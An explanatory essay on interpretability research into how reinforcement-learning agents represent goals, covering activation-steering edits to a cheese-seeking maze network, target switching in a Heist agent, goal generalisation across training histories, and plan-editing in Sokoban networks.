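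The network's design explains much of the agreement, and possibly the exceptions too. Each activation at this layer depends on only part of the picture, so the cheese vector is zero except in an area around the cheese. The cheese's contribution to an activation can change as the mouse moves only if that activation depends on both the cheese and the mouse's starting or current square. When both squares are far enough from the cheese, no activation does, so subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations the network would compute without the cheese. The edit can fail to match them only when either square is near the cheese, which may always be the case in a small maze.

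In a large maze, the activations around a distant piece of cheese don't depend on where the mouse is, so they can't represent whether the mouse is about to pursue it. The network has to determine that in later layers.

Turner later tried the method on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, having put an 80% chance on it clearly working for at least seven of the fourteen. It worked for every network that ever goes out of its way for cheese, though the result was ambiguous for the one with a 2 by 2 training region, which rarely does. In the 14 by 14 network, subtracting the vector made the agent weakly avoid the cheese in one maze, as if the edit had more than cancelled the cheese's effect.

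The 6 by 6 network is a problem for Grietzer's explanation, because adding the cheese vector did make that agent seek cheese more in at least one maze. Seeing the cheese may therefore be a matter of degree. Doubling the normal signal doesn't affect the 5 by 5 network, but it might affect a network whose response hasn't levelled off. The edits to channel 55 also worked better at about nine times the normal strength, although most of them marked places where the network saw no cheese.

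### The top-right vector

A member of Turner's team objected that if this kind of edit was generally useful, they should have found more than one vector. Turner had already failed to find others in January 2023, but agreed and tried again with a better understanding of the network. Grietzer had noticed that the agent is more attracted to the top right when the maze has an open path to the extreme corner. Turner therefore made a copy of a maze with an extra corridor leading to that corner, put the mouse on the starting square in both versions, and subtracted:

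top-right vector = A(maze with corridor, start) − A(original maze, start)

Mini and colleagues print the formula with the subtraction in the opposite order from Turner's post, but the caption to their picture of the two mazes matches the post.

In some mazes the unedited agent heads for the top right but settles in a dead end well below it. When Turner added the top-right vector, the agent went all the way to the corner. In the 100 mazes that Mini and colleagues tested, adding the vector also made the agent more likely to choose the path to the corner at the decision square. The effect was usually weaker in small mazes, and one small maze showed no effect.

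The edit's effect varied irregularly with its strength. In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect, and adding the whole vector strongly attracted the agent to the corner. Adding five or ten times the vector did little more than make the agent go up once it was in the right-hand column. At twenty times, the agent became much more likely to go down or left wherever it was.

Subtracting the top-right vector didn't make the agent less likely to go to the corner, and Turner didn't know why. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network represents the "priority" of going to the corner and that adding the vector raises that priority, but then subtracting the vector should lower it.

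A simpler explanation covers both vectors. The top-right vector may represent the extra corridor, which an ordinary maze doesn't have, so an experimenter can add it but has nothing to remove. The cheese is already in the maze, so an experimenter can remove it but gains little by adding it again. Two further tests would check this. Subtracting the top-right vector in a maze with the corridor should make the agent less attracted to the corner. Adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese should make the agent go to the empty square where the cheese had been. The channel edits come close to the second test, since they often attracted the agent to a chosen square in mazes without cheese.

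The top-right vector also seems tied to a place in the picture. A vector from one maze often works in another, but a vector from a 3 by 3 maze sent the agent to the middle of a larger one. The game draws small mazes in the middle of the picture, so the corner of the 3 by 3 maze is near the centre of the larger maze. If the vector had increased a general desire for corners, it should have sent the agent to the larger maze's corner. But this result doesn't show whether the vector makes the agent believe the corner is at that place in the picture or makes that place its goal, since either would send it to the middle.

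Turner also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, and the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the two edits didn't interfere with each other. This may be because one changes the activations around the cheese and the other changes those around the corridor, which are usually different activations. If so, the vectors should interfere most when the cheese is close to the corner.

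### The smell of a doughnut

Turner calls these "motivational vectors" and explains the hope behind them with an analogy. In his analogy, we record someone's brain activity while they watch television at home and smell a doughnut, then record it again without the doughnut. We subtract the second recording from the first and add the difference to their brain activity later at work, which makes them want to eat more doughnuts.

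But the two recordings differ in what the person smells, so the edit may just make them smell a doughnut at work, and the smell might then make them want one. They would look in the kitchen whether the edit caused the desire directly or through the smell. We could ask a person whether they can smell doughnuts or just want one, but we can't ask the maze network, and its behaviour is the same in both cases.

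The answer matters because Turner's team hoped the method would apply much more broadly. They conjectured that researchers could make a "niceness vector" for a language model by comparing its activations on prompts that lead to nice and unkind replies, then add it to make the model nicer in general. The maze results support this conjecture more if the vectors change the agent's motives than if they only hide and reveal objects. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the cheese vector may be mostly a neat trick for settings where one obvious feature affects the agent's decisions. Later work on language models has to settle whether the conjecture is true.

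### The dispute over channel 55

A commenter on the original post by Mini and colleagues made the same kind of objection to the channel edits. The commenter asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it could just encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese would most obviously change the agent's model of where it is, and the activations in channel 55 do move with the cheese.

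Grietzer answered that channels such as 42 and 88 seem to encourage the agent to pursue the cheese under different conditions, so each is a "perceptual gate" to a particular kind of pursuit.

Turner answered that changing the agent's belief about where the cheese is counts as changing its motivation. Turner defines "cheese-seeking motivation" as the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a target in the maze, where the target follows the cheese if there is any. Channel 55 is part of that computation. Turner added that any motivation must eventually reduce to simple operations, none of which looks like motivation on its own, and that people will find this strange the first few times they see it.

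The reader agreed that motivation is made of simpler parts and that editing a belief can redirect an agent. But the reader still objected that if an agent is clever and makes complicated plans, changing its beliefs about the world won't reliably produce a chosen kind of behaviour, such as "put the red balls in the blue basket". The reader thought an agent might also have parts that do allow this kind of control, and would reserve the word "values" for those.

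Steering an agent by changing its beliefs can be difficult. If a robot wants to recharge its battery, an engineer can get it into the kitchen by making it believe the charger is there. But to get it to put red balls in a blue basket, the engineer would have to make it believe something odder, such as that the charger switches on when the basket is full. A clever robot might fill the basket once, notice that it hadn't been charged and stop, or it might find a quicker way to make the basket look full. Editing the robot's goal directly would avoid these problems. The mouse is easier to deceive than the robot because it has no memory, so it can't learn from reaching a square with no cheese.

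Turner, who led the maze project, agreed with the reader that edits to beliefs wouldn't give this kind of control, and didn't think it "very practical to retarget the search for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's). Turner was interested in how training produces motivations and how they are built, because that might help developers design training that produces the ones they want. Turner was also interested in new techniques for steering networks. So Turner didn't offer the project as evidence that Wentworth's proposal would work on the systems Wentworth had in mind.

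### How well does each reading fit?

The dispute is about the second of the five claims in the stored-goal picture, that the goal is distinct from the agent's beliefs and skills. The reader's description of channel 55 as a record of where the cheese is fits most of the results. Such a record should depend on the cheese's position and very little on the walls, and the cheese vector does. Removing the record should have much the same effect as removing the cheese, and it usually does. Edits should also tend to fail where the agent would ignore real cheese, and many do.

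Grietzer has a point, because channel 42 influences the agent only in certain parts of the maze, which doesn't fit a single record that every later layer uses in the same way. But the gates Grietzer describes could be in the later layers. Several channels might only record where the cheese is, and later layers might use one record only when the cheese is near the corner and another more widely. An experimenter could test this by moving the real cheese and checking whether a channel's activations weaken in places where that channel has no influence. If they stay the same, the channel is only recording the cheese's location, and later layers determine when that record affects the agent.

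Turner's reply is harder to test because it includes no prediction about these experiments that the reader would reject. It is mainly a proposal about how to use the word "motivation", and it seems to count too much as a change of motivation. If I move your keys, you will go to a different drawer, but nobody would say that I had changed what you want. Turner could answer that this network may contain nothing more to change. That factual claim would be false if somebody found activations that raise or lower the agent's interest in cheese everywhere in the maze without altering the record of the cheese's position. The team looked for something like this with the cheese vector and found an effect tied to one place, but this was only one method, applied mainly at one layer.

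Another commenter was fairly sure that the agent stops seeing the cheese, and proposed a test that needs no new training. At the input, subtracting the difference between the pictures with and without cheese just erases the cheese. The commenter expected the same subtraction to keep working in later layers as long as the network was still identifying what was in the picture. The layer where it stopped working would be where the agent had started to plan its moves.

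Subtracting the cheese vector could also stop working in later layers because they mix the position of the cheese with that of the mouse. Near the output, for example, Betley found channels that represent directions such as "up". If the cheese is above the starting square, a cheese vector from one of those layers might contain "go up", and subtracting it would discourage the mouse from going up everywhere, even where that leads away from the cheese. The experimenter could compute a new vector for every square the mouse visits, but subtracting it would then give exactly the activations for a maze without cheese, at every layer, and the test would always succeed. With a single vector, the test would show how far the network had combined the cheese's position with the mouse's, which isn't quite the same as showing when it starts to plan.

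### An experiment that could separate them

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran an experiment that is a good model for a better test. They trained language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed a model's internal representation of one written state, without changing the text, and checked what it wrote next. In two versions of the task, the next state followed from the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions.

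The edit might still have pushed the model straight toward a particular answer. To rule this out, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed but changed the next move, and the model's answer tended to change to match. So later parts of the network were using the edited state as they would a real one.

The maze edits pass an informal version of this test. The walls differ from maze to maze, and an edit that marks a place often makes the mouse follow whatever corridors lead there, which an edit that only pushed the mouse left or right couldn't do. This doesn't show whether the mark is a belief or a destination, because the mouse would have to combine either one with the layout of the walls to find its way.

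Shih and colleagues also give a reason to trust some edits more than others. In two language tasks, they tested function vectors, a common type of steering vector built by averaging activations over examples of a task. The vectors worked when they were 77 times as large as the change that normally occurs in one model, and 26 times as large in the other, but had almost no effect at the normal size. An edit can therefore succeed without recreating the network's normal state. This is a concern for the oversized edits to channel 55, but much less so for the cheese vector, whose size is exactly that of the change that real cheese makes on the starting square.

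To tell beliefs and goals apart, an experimenter needs to change what the agent seeks while it still registers the cheese. This would require training a new network. Suppose every maze contains a piece of cheese and a gem, and only one of them gives a reward. In some levels the colour of the walls indicates which one, and in others a symbol beside the mouse does. Once the network has learned this, researchers would look for activations that follow the position of the cheese and for others that indicate the current target whichever clue the level uses.

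If the network keeps its goal separate from its beliefs, editing each kind should have a different effect:

| Edit | Mouse is after the cheese | Mouse is after the gem |
|---|---|---|
| Move the recorded position of the cheese | Goes to the false position | Still goes to the gem |
| Switch the current target | Goes to the gem | Goes to the cheese |

The researchers would also have to move the gem to new places after switching the target. If the mouse followed it while the record of the cheese stayed accurate, the edit would have changed what the mouse was seeking without hiding anything from it.

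The two clues are there to rule out the explanation that the second edit only gave the mouse a false belief about the walls. If wall colour were the only clue to the target, a critic could defend that explanation by saying that the mouse's real goal had always been "get whichever object the colour favours". But an activation that indicates "gem" both for blue walls and for a symbol isn't a belief about either of them. A critic could still call it a belief about which object gives the reward, and the disagreement would then depend on what we mean by a goal.

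The results might not fit the table. The network could weaken its record of the cheese whenever the gem was the target, so that the same activations represented both where the cheese was and whether to go there. That would be close to Grietzer's perceptual gates, and it would support Turner's view that there is no separate motivation to find. Moving the recorded position of the cheese might also draw the mouse toward the new position even when it was seeking the gem. The supposed record would then be a destination, or at least something that attracts the mouse regardless of its current goal.

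A simpler version of the test uses only cheese. Reaching it earns a reward in mazes with blue walls and a penalty in mazes with red walls. If the same edit, which marks cheese where there is none, attracts the mouse in blue mazes and repels it in red ones, then the edited activation must encode the cheese's location rather than a command to approach it. The rest of the network would then use that location to approach or avoid the cheese, depending on the wall color.

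Neither test can be run on the mouse that Mini and colleagues studied, because its training never made it seek anything but cheese while the cheese was in view. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends their work to an agent with several possible targets, which is closer to what the experiment requires.

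## How do agents with several possible targets represent the current one?

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town studied a network that collects several objects in a fixed order. In most of its layers, the same channels seem to serve every object, but their activation strength differs from one object to another. Adding the same number throughout a layer can switch the agent's target. But this edit, like the edits to the maze network, may work by changing which objects the network represents as still present.

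The network plays Heist, a maze game from the same collection as the cheese game. A level has up to three keys and a gem, and the locks force the player to collect the blue key, then the green, then the red, before it can reach the gem. The network has five convolutional layers (the cheese network has 15), followed by a few layers in which every output depends on every input. The researchers chose a small network so they would have less to examine. It trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels and mastered the game.

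The researchers had hoped to study how an agent weighs several targets against each other. But when they removed the locks so the agent could go straight to the gem, it still went for the blue key first 93% of the time.

### The same channels for four objects

To see how the network distinguishes the objects, the researchers used a T-shaped maze with the agent at the foot and one object at the end of an arm. They recorded a single run and, at each step, gave the network four versions of the picture, with a blue key, green key, red key or gem in the same spot. For each version, they averaged each channel's activations over the whole grid.

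The same channels were active for all four objects, at different levels, with no separate set for each object. As the agent moved, the average activations for the four objects rose and fell together. The correlation between them averaged 0.956 in a layer called conv3a and 0.931 in a later layer, conv4a.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. The four pictures differ only in one object, and the agent makes the same moves in all of them, so most of what changes from step to step is the same in each. The difference in level is more interesting, but with only one object in the maze, the object the network sees is also the agent's target. A channel that responded slightly more to green pixels than to blue ones would produce different levels even if it had nothing to do with choosing a target.

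### Adding one number to a whole layer

A better test is to change the level and see whether the agent changes its target. The researchers built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different object in each of its four arms, and they varied each object's position within its arm from trial to trial. Then they added the same number, an offset, to every activation in a layer, and tried many offsets. These are the most striking results:

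| Layer | Offset | Object collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | None | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |
| conv1a | Best offset for the gem | Gem, 50% |

The agent could still find its way, but at the most extreme offsets it more often collected nothing. Steering vectors like those Mini and colleagues used on the maze network were much less effective here.

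An offset sent the agent to the green key in 94% of trials, even though it is the same at every point of the grid and so, unlike an edit to channel 55 of the maze network, doesn't mark a place. The agent's network may have combined the offset with its own information about where the key was, which would be closer to switching a goal than anything the maze experiments achieved. But the offset might instead have biased the agent toward one arm of the maze. To rule this out, the researchers would also have to move the objects from arm to arm.

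Either way, an offset gives much less direct control than agent B's register, which anyone can set to the square they want. The researchers couldn't predict which target an offset would produce and had to find out by trial and error. The layers also don't share one scale, since the best offset for the red key is negative in conv4a and positive in conv2a. Some targets were hard to reach from some layers. In conv4a, no offset sent the agent to the gem more than about 3% of the time.

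The researchers think the red key is difficult because it always comes last of the three in training, so the network has learned most strongly not to go for it first. They suggest an edit to conv1a can bypass the learned order because it takes effect before the network combines its information about the targets.

### Marking the places still to visit

To find out why the level matters, the researchers followed the channels through whole games. The average activation in many of them jumped each time the agent collected an object. In channel 18 of conv4a, it rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 by the end. This channel's activations are strongly negative along the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that spot go to nearly zero, which the researchers call spatial gating.

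Activations are very negative early in a game, so raising them all makes the layer resemble a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This could explain why the agent switches from blue to green. The sizes also roughly match. If the three keys contributed equally to the rise in channel 18, each would add about 4, and an offset of 4.8 sends the agent to the green key. But by the same reasoning, a larger positive offset should send it to the red key. Instead, conv4a needs a negative offset for that, which should make the layer resemble a stage even earlier than the start of the game. The researchers don't know why and wonder whether it is "some kind of wraparound effect".

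They then tested the mechanism more directly in the cross-shaped maze by setting the activations in three of the four arms to zero. The walls were unchanged, so the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the remaining arm every time. When the researchers shuffled the objects, the agent avoided the zeroed arms whatever was in them. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough, and leaving out just one of the 13 reduced the success rate by up to 25%.

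The researchers describe the negative activations both as suppressing targets that the agent should leave for later and as marking places worth visiting. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. If the negative activations suppressed targets, setting the activations in an arm to zero should make the agent more likely to go there. It made the agent less likely to do so, which favours the second description.

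The negative activations may also not be what causes the effect. If this network turns negative numbers into zero right after the edited layer, as the maze network does, setting a negative activation to zero changes nothing, and the effect must come from positive activations that the edit erased along with the negative ones. Zeroing only the negative activations in an arm, and then only the positive ones, would test this.

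The experimenters succeeded in every trial by removing whatever attracted the agent to three of the arms, which left it one place to go. They didn't write in a new target. Subtracting the cheese vector from the maze network had a similar effect, and in both cases the agent may simply have stopped registering an object. One could test this by erasing the three objects from the picture and seeing whether the agent behaves the same way.

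The offset may also change only the agent's information about the game, leaving its goal as "collect whatever comes next". If raising the activations makes the layer resemble a later stage of the game, the agent may be going to the green key because it registers the blue one as already collected. An experimenter could test this by checking whether the network's later layers still contain the position of the blue key while the offset is sending the agent to the green one.

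### Reading the target layer by layer

The researchers also looked for the current target with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with the weights fitted to predict some fact. They fitted one set of probes to predict which object the agent should get next, and another to predict the direction in which it should move:

| Layer | Direction | Current target |
|---|---|---|
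| conv1a | 25% | 20% |
| conv2a | 43% | 97% |
| conv3a | 64% | 99% |
| conv4a | 52% | 98% |
| fc1 | 63% | 88% |
| fc2 | 67% | 77% |
| fc3 | 21% | 20% |

They conclude that the network's convolutional layers identify the target, and the fully connected layers (fc1 to fc3) then turn it into a direction.

The first half of this is better supported than the second. Direction is almost as easy to predict from conv3a as from fc2, so the network doesn't seem to select a target before computing the direction. The fc3 results are odd because the last layers have to determine the agent's move, yet the probe can't find the direction there. The researchers say the network has by then compressed everything into action probabilities and an estimate of future reward, but compression shouldn't hide the direction the agent is about to move. The probe may just have fitted badly.

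Something similar may have happened in conv1a. A probe on the whole layer does no better than chance at identifying the target, but individual channels detect objects with over 90% accuracy (five for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem). A probe with access to all the channels should be able to use these, unless it was trained on a different task or did not train well.

Even a probe accuracy of 99.3% is weaker evidence of a stored goal than it seems. In normal play, the target is the blue key if it is in the maze, and otherwise the green key if that is in the maze. A probe can therefore identify the target perfectly from a list of the remaining objects. The network could compute the target from the image at every step without storing it separately.

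### Shared or dedicated channels?

The Cape Town researchers contrast their network, which reuses the same channels for different objects, with the cheese-tracking channels that Mini and colleagues found. They suggest that a network with one goal may represent it quite differently from how a network with several goals represents them.

The contrast may be smaller than that. The maze network had only one kind of object to find, so a channel for "cheese" and a channel for "somewhere worth going" would look the same in it. If the game had also rewarded the mouse for finding bread, some of the cheese-tracking channels might have tracked bread too. The Heist network has dedicated channels in its first layer but seems to merge their signals later. The two networks also differ in size and training, so the number of goals isn't the only possible reason for any difference between them.

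The researchers also tested whether a channel that responds to all four objects might be a mixture of four signals that a better tool could separate. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are active at a time. Interpretability researchers use them because these numbers often have clearer meanings than the original channels. Even with four times as many numbers as channels, the autoencoders didn't produce separate numbers for separate objects, although the game-playing network performed as well as before when it ran on their output.

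In a related experiment, the researchers set one channel to a chosen value at a single point, and the agent often went to a particular object. Different ranges of values in the same channel corresponded to different objects, and the values in the autoencoders behaved similarly. Most of these edits used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal values, so they are better evidence of what the later layers can respond to than of how the network usually picks a target. The researchers put more weight on the experiment that set activations to zero, because zero is within the normal range.

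They also caution that the offset might redirect the agent through a mechanism that the network never uses in ordinary play. Nearly all the results come from one network at one point in its training. At other points, the spatial gating was still there but the roles of individual channels had changed, so an engineer who located the important channels might have to find them again after further training.

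### Agents that learned one target after another

In Heist, training teaches the agent which object to go for first. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents whose training mostly did not specify this order. Each agent learned to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, in small random mazes. Many then trained on another kind, such as a black ring. The researchers trained 108 agents this way, and others with a worthless second object in the maze, for a total of 298.

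They then put two objects in the maze and recorded which one, if either, the agent reached first. The 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that had never been a goal in training, made 276 pairs. Every agent had 100 attempts at each pair.

An agent in this position could easily have behaved erratically. To find out whether it did, Brown and Young gave each object a score V, using the Elo formula that ranks chess players:

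P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If an agent's choices fit this formula, 24 scores describe its behaviour on all 276 pairs. The formula also limits how its choices on different pairs can relate. Suppose an agent picks a cross over a ring 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, and a ring over a diamond 75% of the time. The odds multiply, so it should pick the cross over the diamond at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If it preferred the diamond to the cross, its choices would not fit the formula.

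The researchers fitted the scores for each agent to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of cases. So the agents had fairly orderly preferences, even among objects they had never had to choose between.

Those preferences usually depended more on shape than on colour. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses of any colour, though one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red things. Black was the least important feature, perhaps because the walls were black too.

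Early goals also survived later training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still had a much stronger preference for blue objects and diamonds than an agent trained only on red crosses. The result was different when the two goals shared a feature. In an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses, the preference for red grew even stronger, but the preference for crosses remained much weaker than in an agent that started with crosses.

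### Predicting preferences from training history

Elo scores summarize the choices an agent has already made. Brown and Young also wanted to predict its choices from its training alone, using a method they call latent policy gradients. They simulate the training of a tiny model instead of training a network with 4.8 million weights. The tiny model has ten adjustable numbers, called latent variables, one for each colour and shape.

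In this model, an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the probability that the agent reaches it is

P = e^v / (1 + e^v)

Simulated training adjusts the latent variables to increase

J = P + τ·h(P)

Here h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P) is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when P is one half, and τ sets its weight. Without this term, training would increase v without limit. The derivative of J with respect to P is 1 + τ log((1 − P)/P), which equals 1 − τv because (1 − P)/P = e^(−v). Training therefore stops when v reaches 1/τ. The fitted value of τ is 0.698, which gives a final v of about 1.43. At that value, the model agent reaches its goal about 81% of the time.

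A simplified case shows how training history affects the value an agent gives each feature. Suppose that every feature starts with a value of 0, that training stops when the goal is worth 1, and that colour and shape are equally easy to learn. If an agent trains only on red crosses, red and cross gain 0.5 each. If it has already trained on red diamonds, red is worth 0.5 when training on red crosses begins. The goal's value then has to rise by only 0.5, so red and cross gain 0.25 each.

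| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the second row, blue and diamond keep their values because nothing in the second stage changes them. In the third row, red gets stronger and cross ends up with half the value it has in the first row. The last two rows differ only in the order of training. The real agents showed all three effects.

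The full method also has a table of numbers, the saliency matrix S, which allows for features that are easier to learn than others and for training on one feature to affect the value of another. If φ is a list that has a 1 for each feature of an object and a 0 for the rest, and w is the list of latent variables, then the object's value is

v = φ · Sw

The researchers fitted S to the behaviour of all the agents together. When the fit starts from zero, the matrix attributes about two-thirds of a red cross's value to its shape, but slightly less than half of a red diamond's. This is consistent with how the agents trained on those two objects behaved.

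The method has 57 fitted parameters and predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of cases. The researchers measured this accuracy on the same data they used to fit the method, although its error was hardly larger on training histories they left out. The method also uses data on how often agents reach neither object, which raises its accuracy. When the researchers considered only the choice between the two objects, the accuracy was 79.03%, which is a fairer comparison with the 89.73% for Elo scores.

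The full method scored 87.71%, compared with 77.28% for a version that used only the last stage of training and 87.10% for one that used both goals but ignored their order. The simplified case suggests why the gap between the full method and the last version was so small. Training on red diamonds and red crosses at the same time would make red worth 0.67 and each shape 0.33, which isn't very different from the last two rows of the table. What an agent has trained on seems to matter a great deal, and usually far more than the order.

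### Orderly preferences without a stored goal

Brown and Young calculated each agent's Elo scores from its behaviour, and the latent variables are part of their model of training. They didn't look for either in the networks' activations, so the scores don't show that an agent stores a list of what it wants.

Two different agents could produce the same scores. The first responds to each feature separately. Red attracts it a little, a cross shape attracts it more, and it goes where the total attraction is strongest. The second stores a description of its target, "red cross", compares each object it sees with the description, and goes to the closest match. Both would choose a red cross over a blue cross and a blue cross over a blue ring. Changing "red" to "blue" in the second agent's description would be enough to reverse its colour preference. The first agent has no such description, so an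 experimenter would have to weaken its response to red and strengthen its response to blue, and might have to make each change in several places.

The agent still preferred blue things and diamonds after training on red crosses. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the second design, in which that training should have overwritten the stored description of a blue diamond and removed the preference. But that training gave the agent little reason to lose the preference, because there were usually no blue diamonds to distract it. The agent might also have stored two descriptions and gone for anything that resembled either.

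## Can plans inside other networks be redirected?

Researchers have found much stronger evidence of planning in some other networks than in the maze agent, and they can often change what those networks plan. But most of their edits change the route to a goal or the map the network plans with, not the goal itself.

A satnav has the same parts. Someone could redirect a driver by deleting a road from the map, drawing a new line over the chosen route, or entering a new destination. Only a new destination makes the satnav calculate a route to somewhere else, and Wentworth proposed this kind of edit.

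### Thinking time in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a network that plays the game about as well as systems with a built-in planner, although nobody had programmed planning into it. It runs its three main layers three times before each move and carries activations over from one move to the next. Both features make search easier, and the maze network lacks them.

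The first evidence of planning was that the network solves more levels if experimenters show it the opening position several times before letting it move. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post by the research group FAR AI, reports that the network often walks in circles at the start of a level, apparently to gain time. When the researchers gave it time to compute before moving, 75% of the loops in the first five steps disappeared. FAR AI released its copy of the network so that others could study a learned optimizer, and in the long term it aims to find and modify such systems' goals.

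A reader of the post asked whether the network might be using the extra time for something else, such as extracting more complex features from the picture. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that helps to answer this. Each level has a dead-end corridor with one box and one target at its far end and another target at its entrance. A second box stands next to the entrance, and an agent that pushes it straight onto the nearer target blocks the corridor for good. With a corridor of length 2, the agent solved at least half the levels without any extra time. It needed two extra steps to do so with a corridor of length 10, and three with length 14. We would expect this pattern if the agent's search spreads back from the far end of the corridor a few squares at a time.

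### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) explains much of the mechanism in FAR AI's network. The network has 96 channels, each a grid laid out like the game board, and the paper calls 59 of them path channels. A high activation at a square of a "right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Other path channels represent the agent's own steps in the same way.

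Suppose a box stands in the middle of a large room, and its target is three squares to the right and two squares down. In simplified form, the network builds a route like this:

1. Filters that read the picture start short pieces of path at the box and at the target. "Right" and "down" both become active on the box's square, and also on the squares from which a push would land the box on the target.
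2. Other filters extend each piece by one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. Weaker filters turn corners, for example by passing activation from "right" to "down", so a path tends to go straight for as long as it can.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop the path from running through them.
4. The filters that extend paths also spread these negative numbers. If a piece of path runs into a wall, the negative activation travels back along it and cancels it.
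5. When two directions are active on the same square, each weakens the other, and the stronger one soon wins.

The pieces from the box and the target meet, and the network now has two good routes, one that goes right first and one that goes down first. Whichever route is slightly stronger on the box's square suppresses the other. If a wall is two squares to the right of the box, negative activation spreads from the wall back to the box, and the down-first route suppresses the other.

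The network then turns the box's route into steps for the agent. The agent's channels copy the route, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box, and add a path from the agent to the box. Four channels pick out the next step at the agent's square, another four spread it across the grid, and the last layers turn it into an action. After each move, the picture changes, and the filters that detect the agent and the boxes erase the completed step from the plan.

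Two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network holds the later push in separate long-term channels until the agent has made the earlier one.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. When they erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the network solved 57.6% fewer levels, compared with 10.5% fewer for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. They also tested the pruning step by making the negative activations positive. The neighbouring part of the plan then failed to fade in 85% of cases for the long-term channels and 49% for the short-term ones. In one level, the network planned a route through a wall.

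The same structures appeared in four more networks trained separately. In the main network, the competition between directions formed after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps and only grew stronger after that. Following Wentworth's advice to retarget early would mean acting very early here, since part of the planner was in place before training was 1% complete.

Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent by one square also sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

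### Sending a box the long way round

Bush and colleagues edited the plans of a similar network they had trained. For each square, they used linear probes to find a pattern of activations for each direction in which the agent might next push a box off that square, and another for never pushing a box off it. They found similar patterns for the agent's own steps.

They then built levels with a short route and a long route. In one set of levels the agent walked a route to reach the boxes, and in the other it pushed a box along a route to a target. The unedited agent took the short route. To redirect it, they added the "never" pattern to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction to the first square of the long route until the agent or the box had set off along it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent used the long route and solved the level.

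| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same edit, random patterns | Box goes the long way | Same edit, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between patterns. Any large disturbance on the short route may sometimes make the agent avoid it. This makes the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer much weaker evidence than the 80.6% in the third.

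The agent stayed competent after these edits, and the network did some of the planning itself. The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. The edits worked less well without the "never" patterns, especially for the agent's own walk, so much of the effect came from closing the short route. The network then found another way, as it also did when the researchers added a wall in the middle of a level. Similarly, the Heist agent went to the one arm of its maze that the researchers hadn't erased.

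An edit can also improve a plan. Bush and colleagues took 200 corridor levels that the agent always failed unless it had time to think. They added a pattern representing either the agent stepping into the corridor or the agent pushing the nearby box out of the way, and the agent could then solve levels it had been failing. In the second layer, the pattern for the agent's step worked well, while the pattern for the box did no better than a random one. In the third layer, the pattern for the box worked much better than the one for the agent's step. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks its plans for conflicts around the second layer, so a pattern for the agent's path has to be added before then to affect what happens to the box.

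Taufeeque and colleagues could edit path channels directly, without probes. In 10,000 positions, they tried to make the agent take a different next step from the one it was about to take:

| Channels edited | Agent takes the new step |
|---|---|
| Next step, spread across the grid | 99.7% |
| Next step, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |

The highest scores are the weakest evidence about planning, because the channels behind them are almost at the output. Overwriting them is much like turning agent A round in the corridor by replacing "right" with "left". The score for agent paths is low partly because the agent-path channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included positions where it was. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study of the same network, used linear probes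 to make its edits, which succeeded in 82.5% of cases for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

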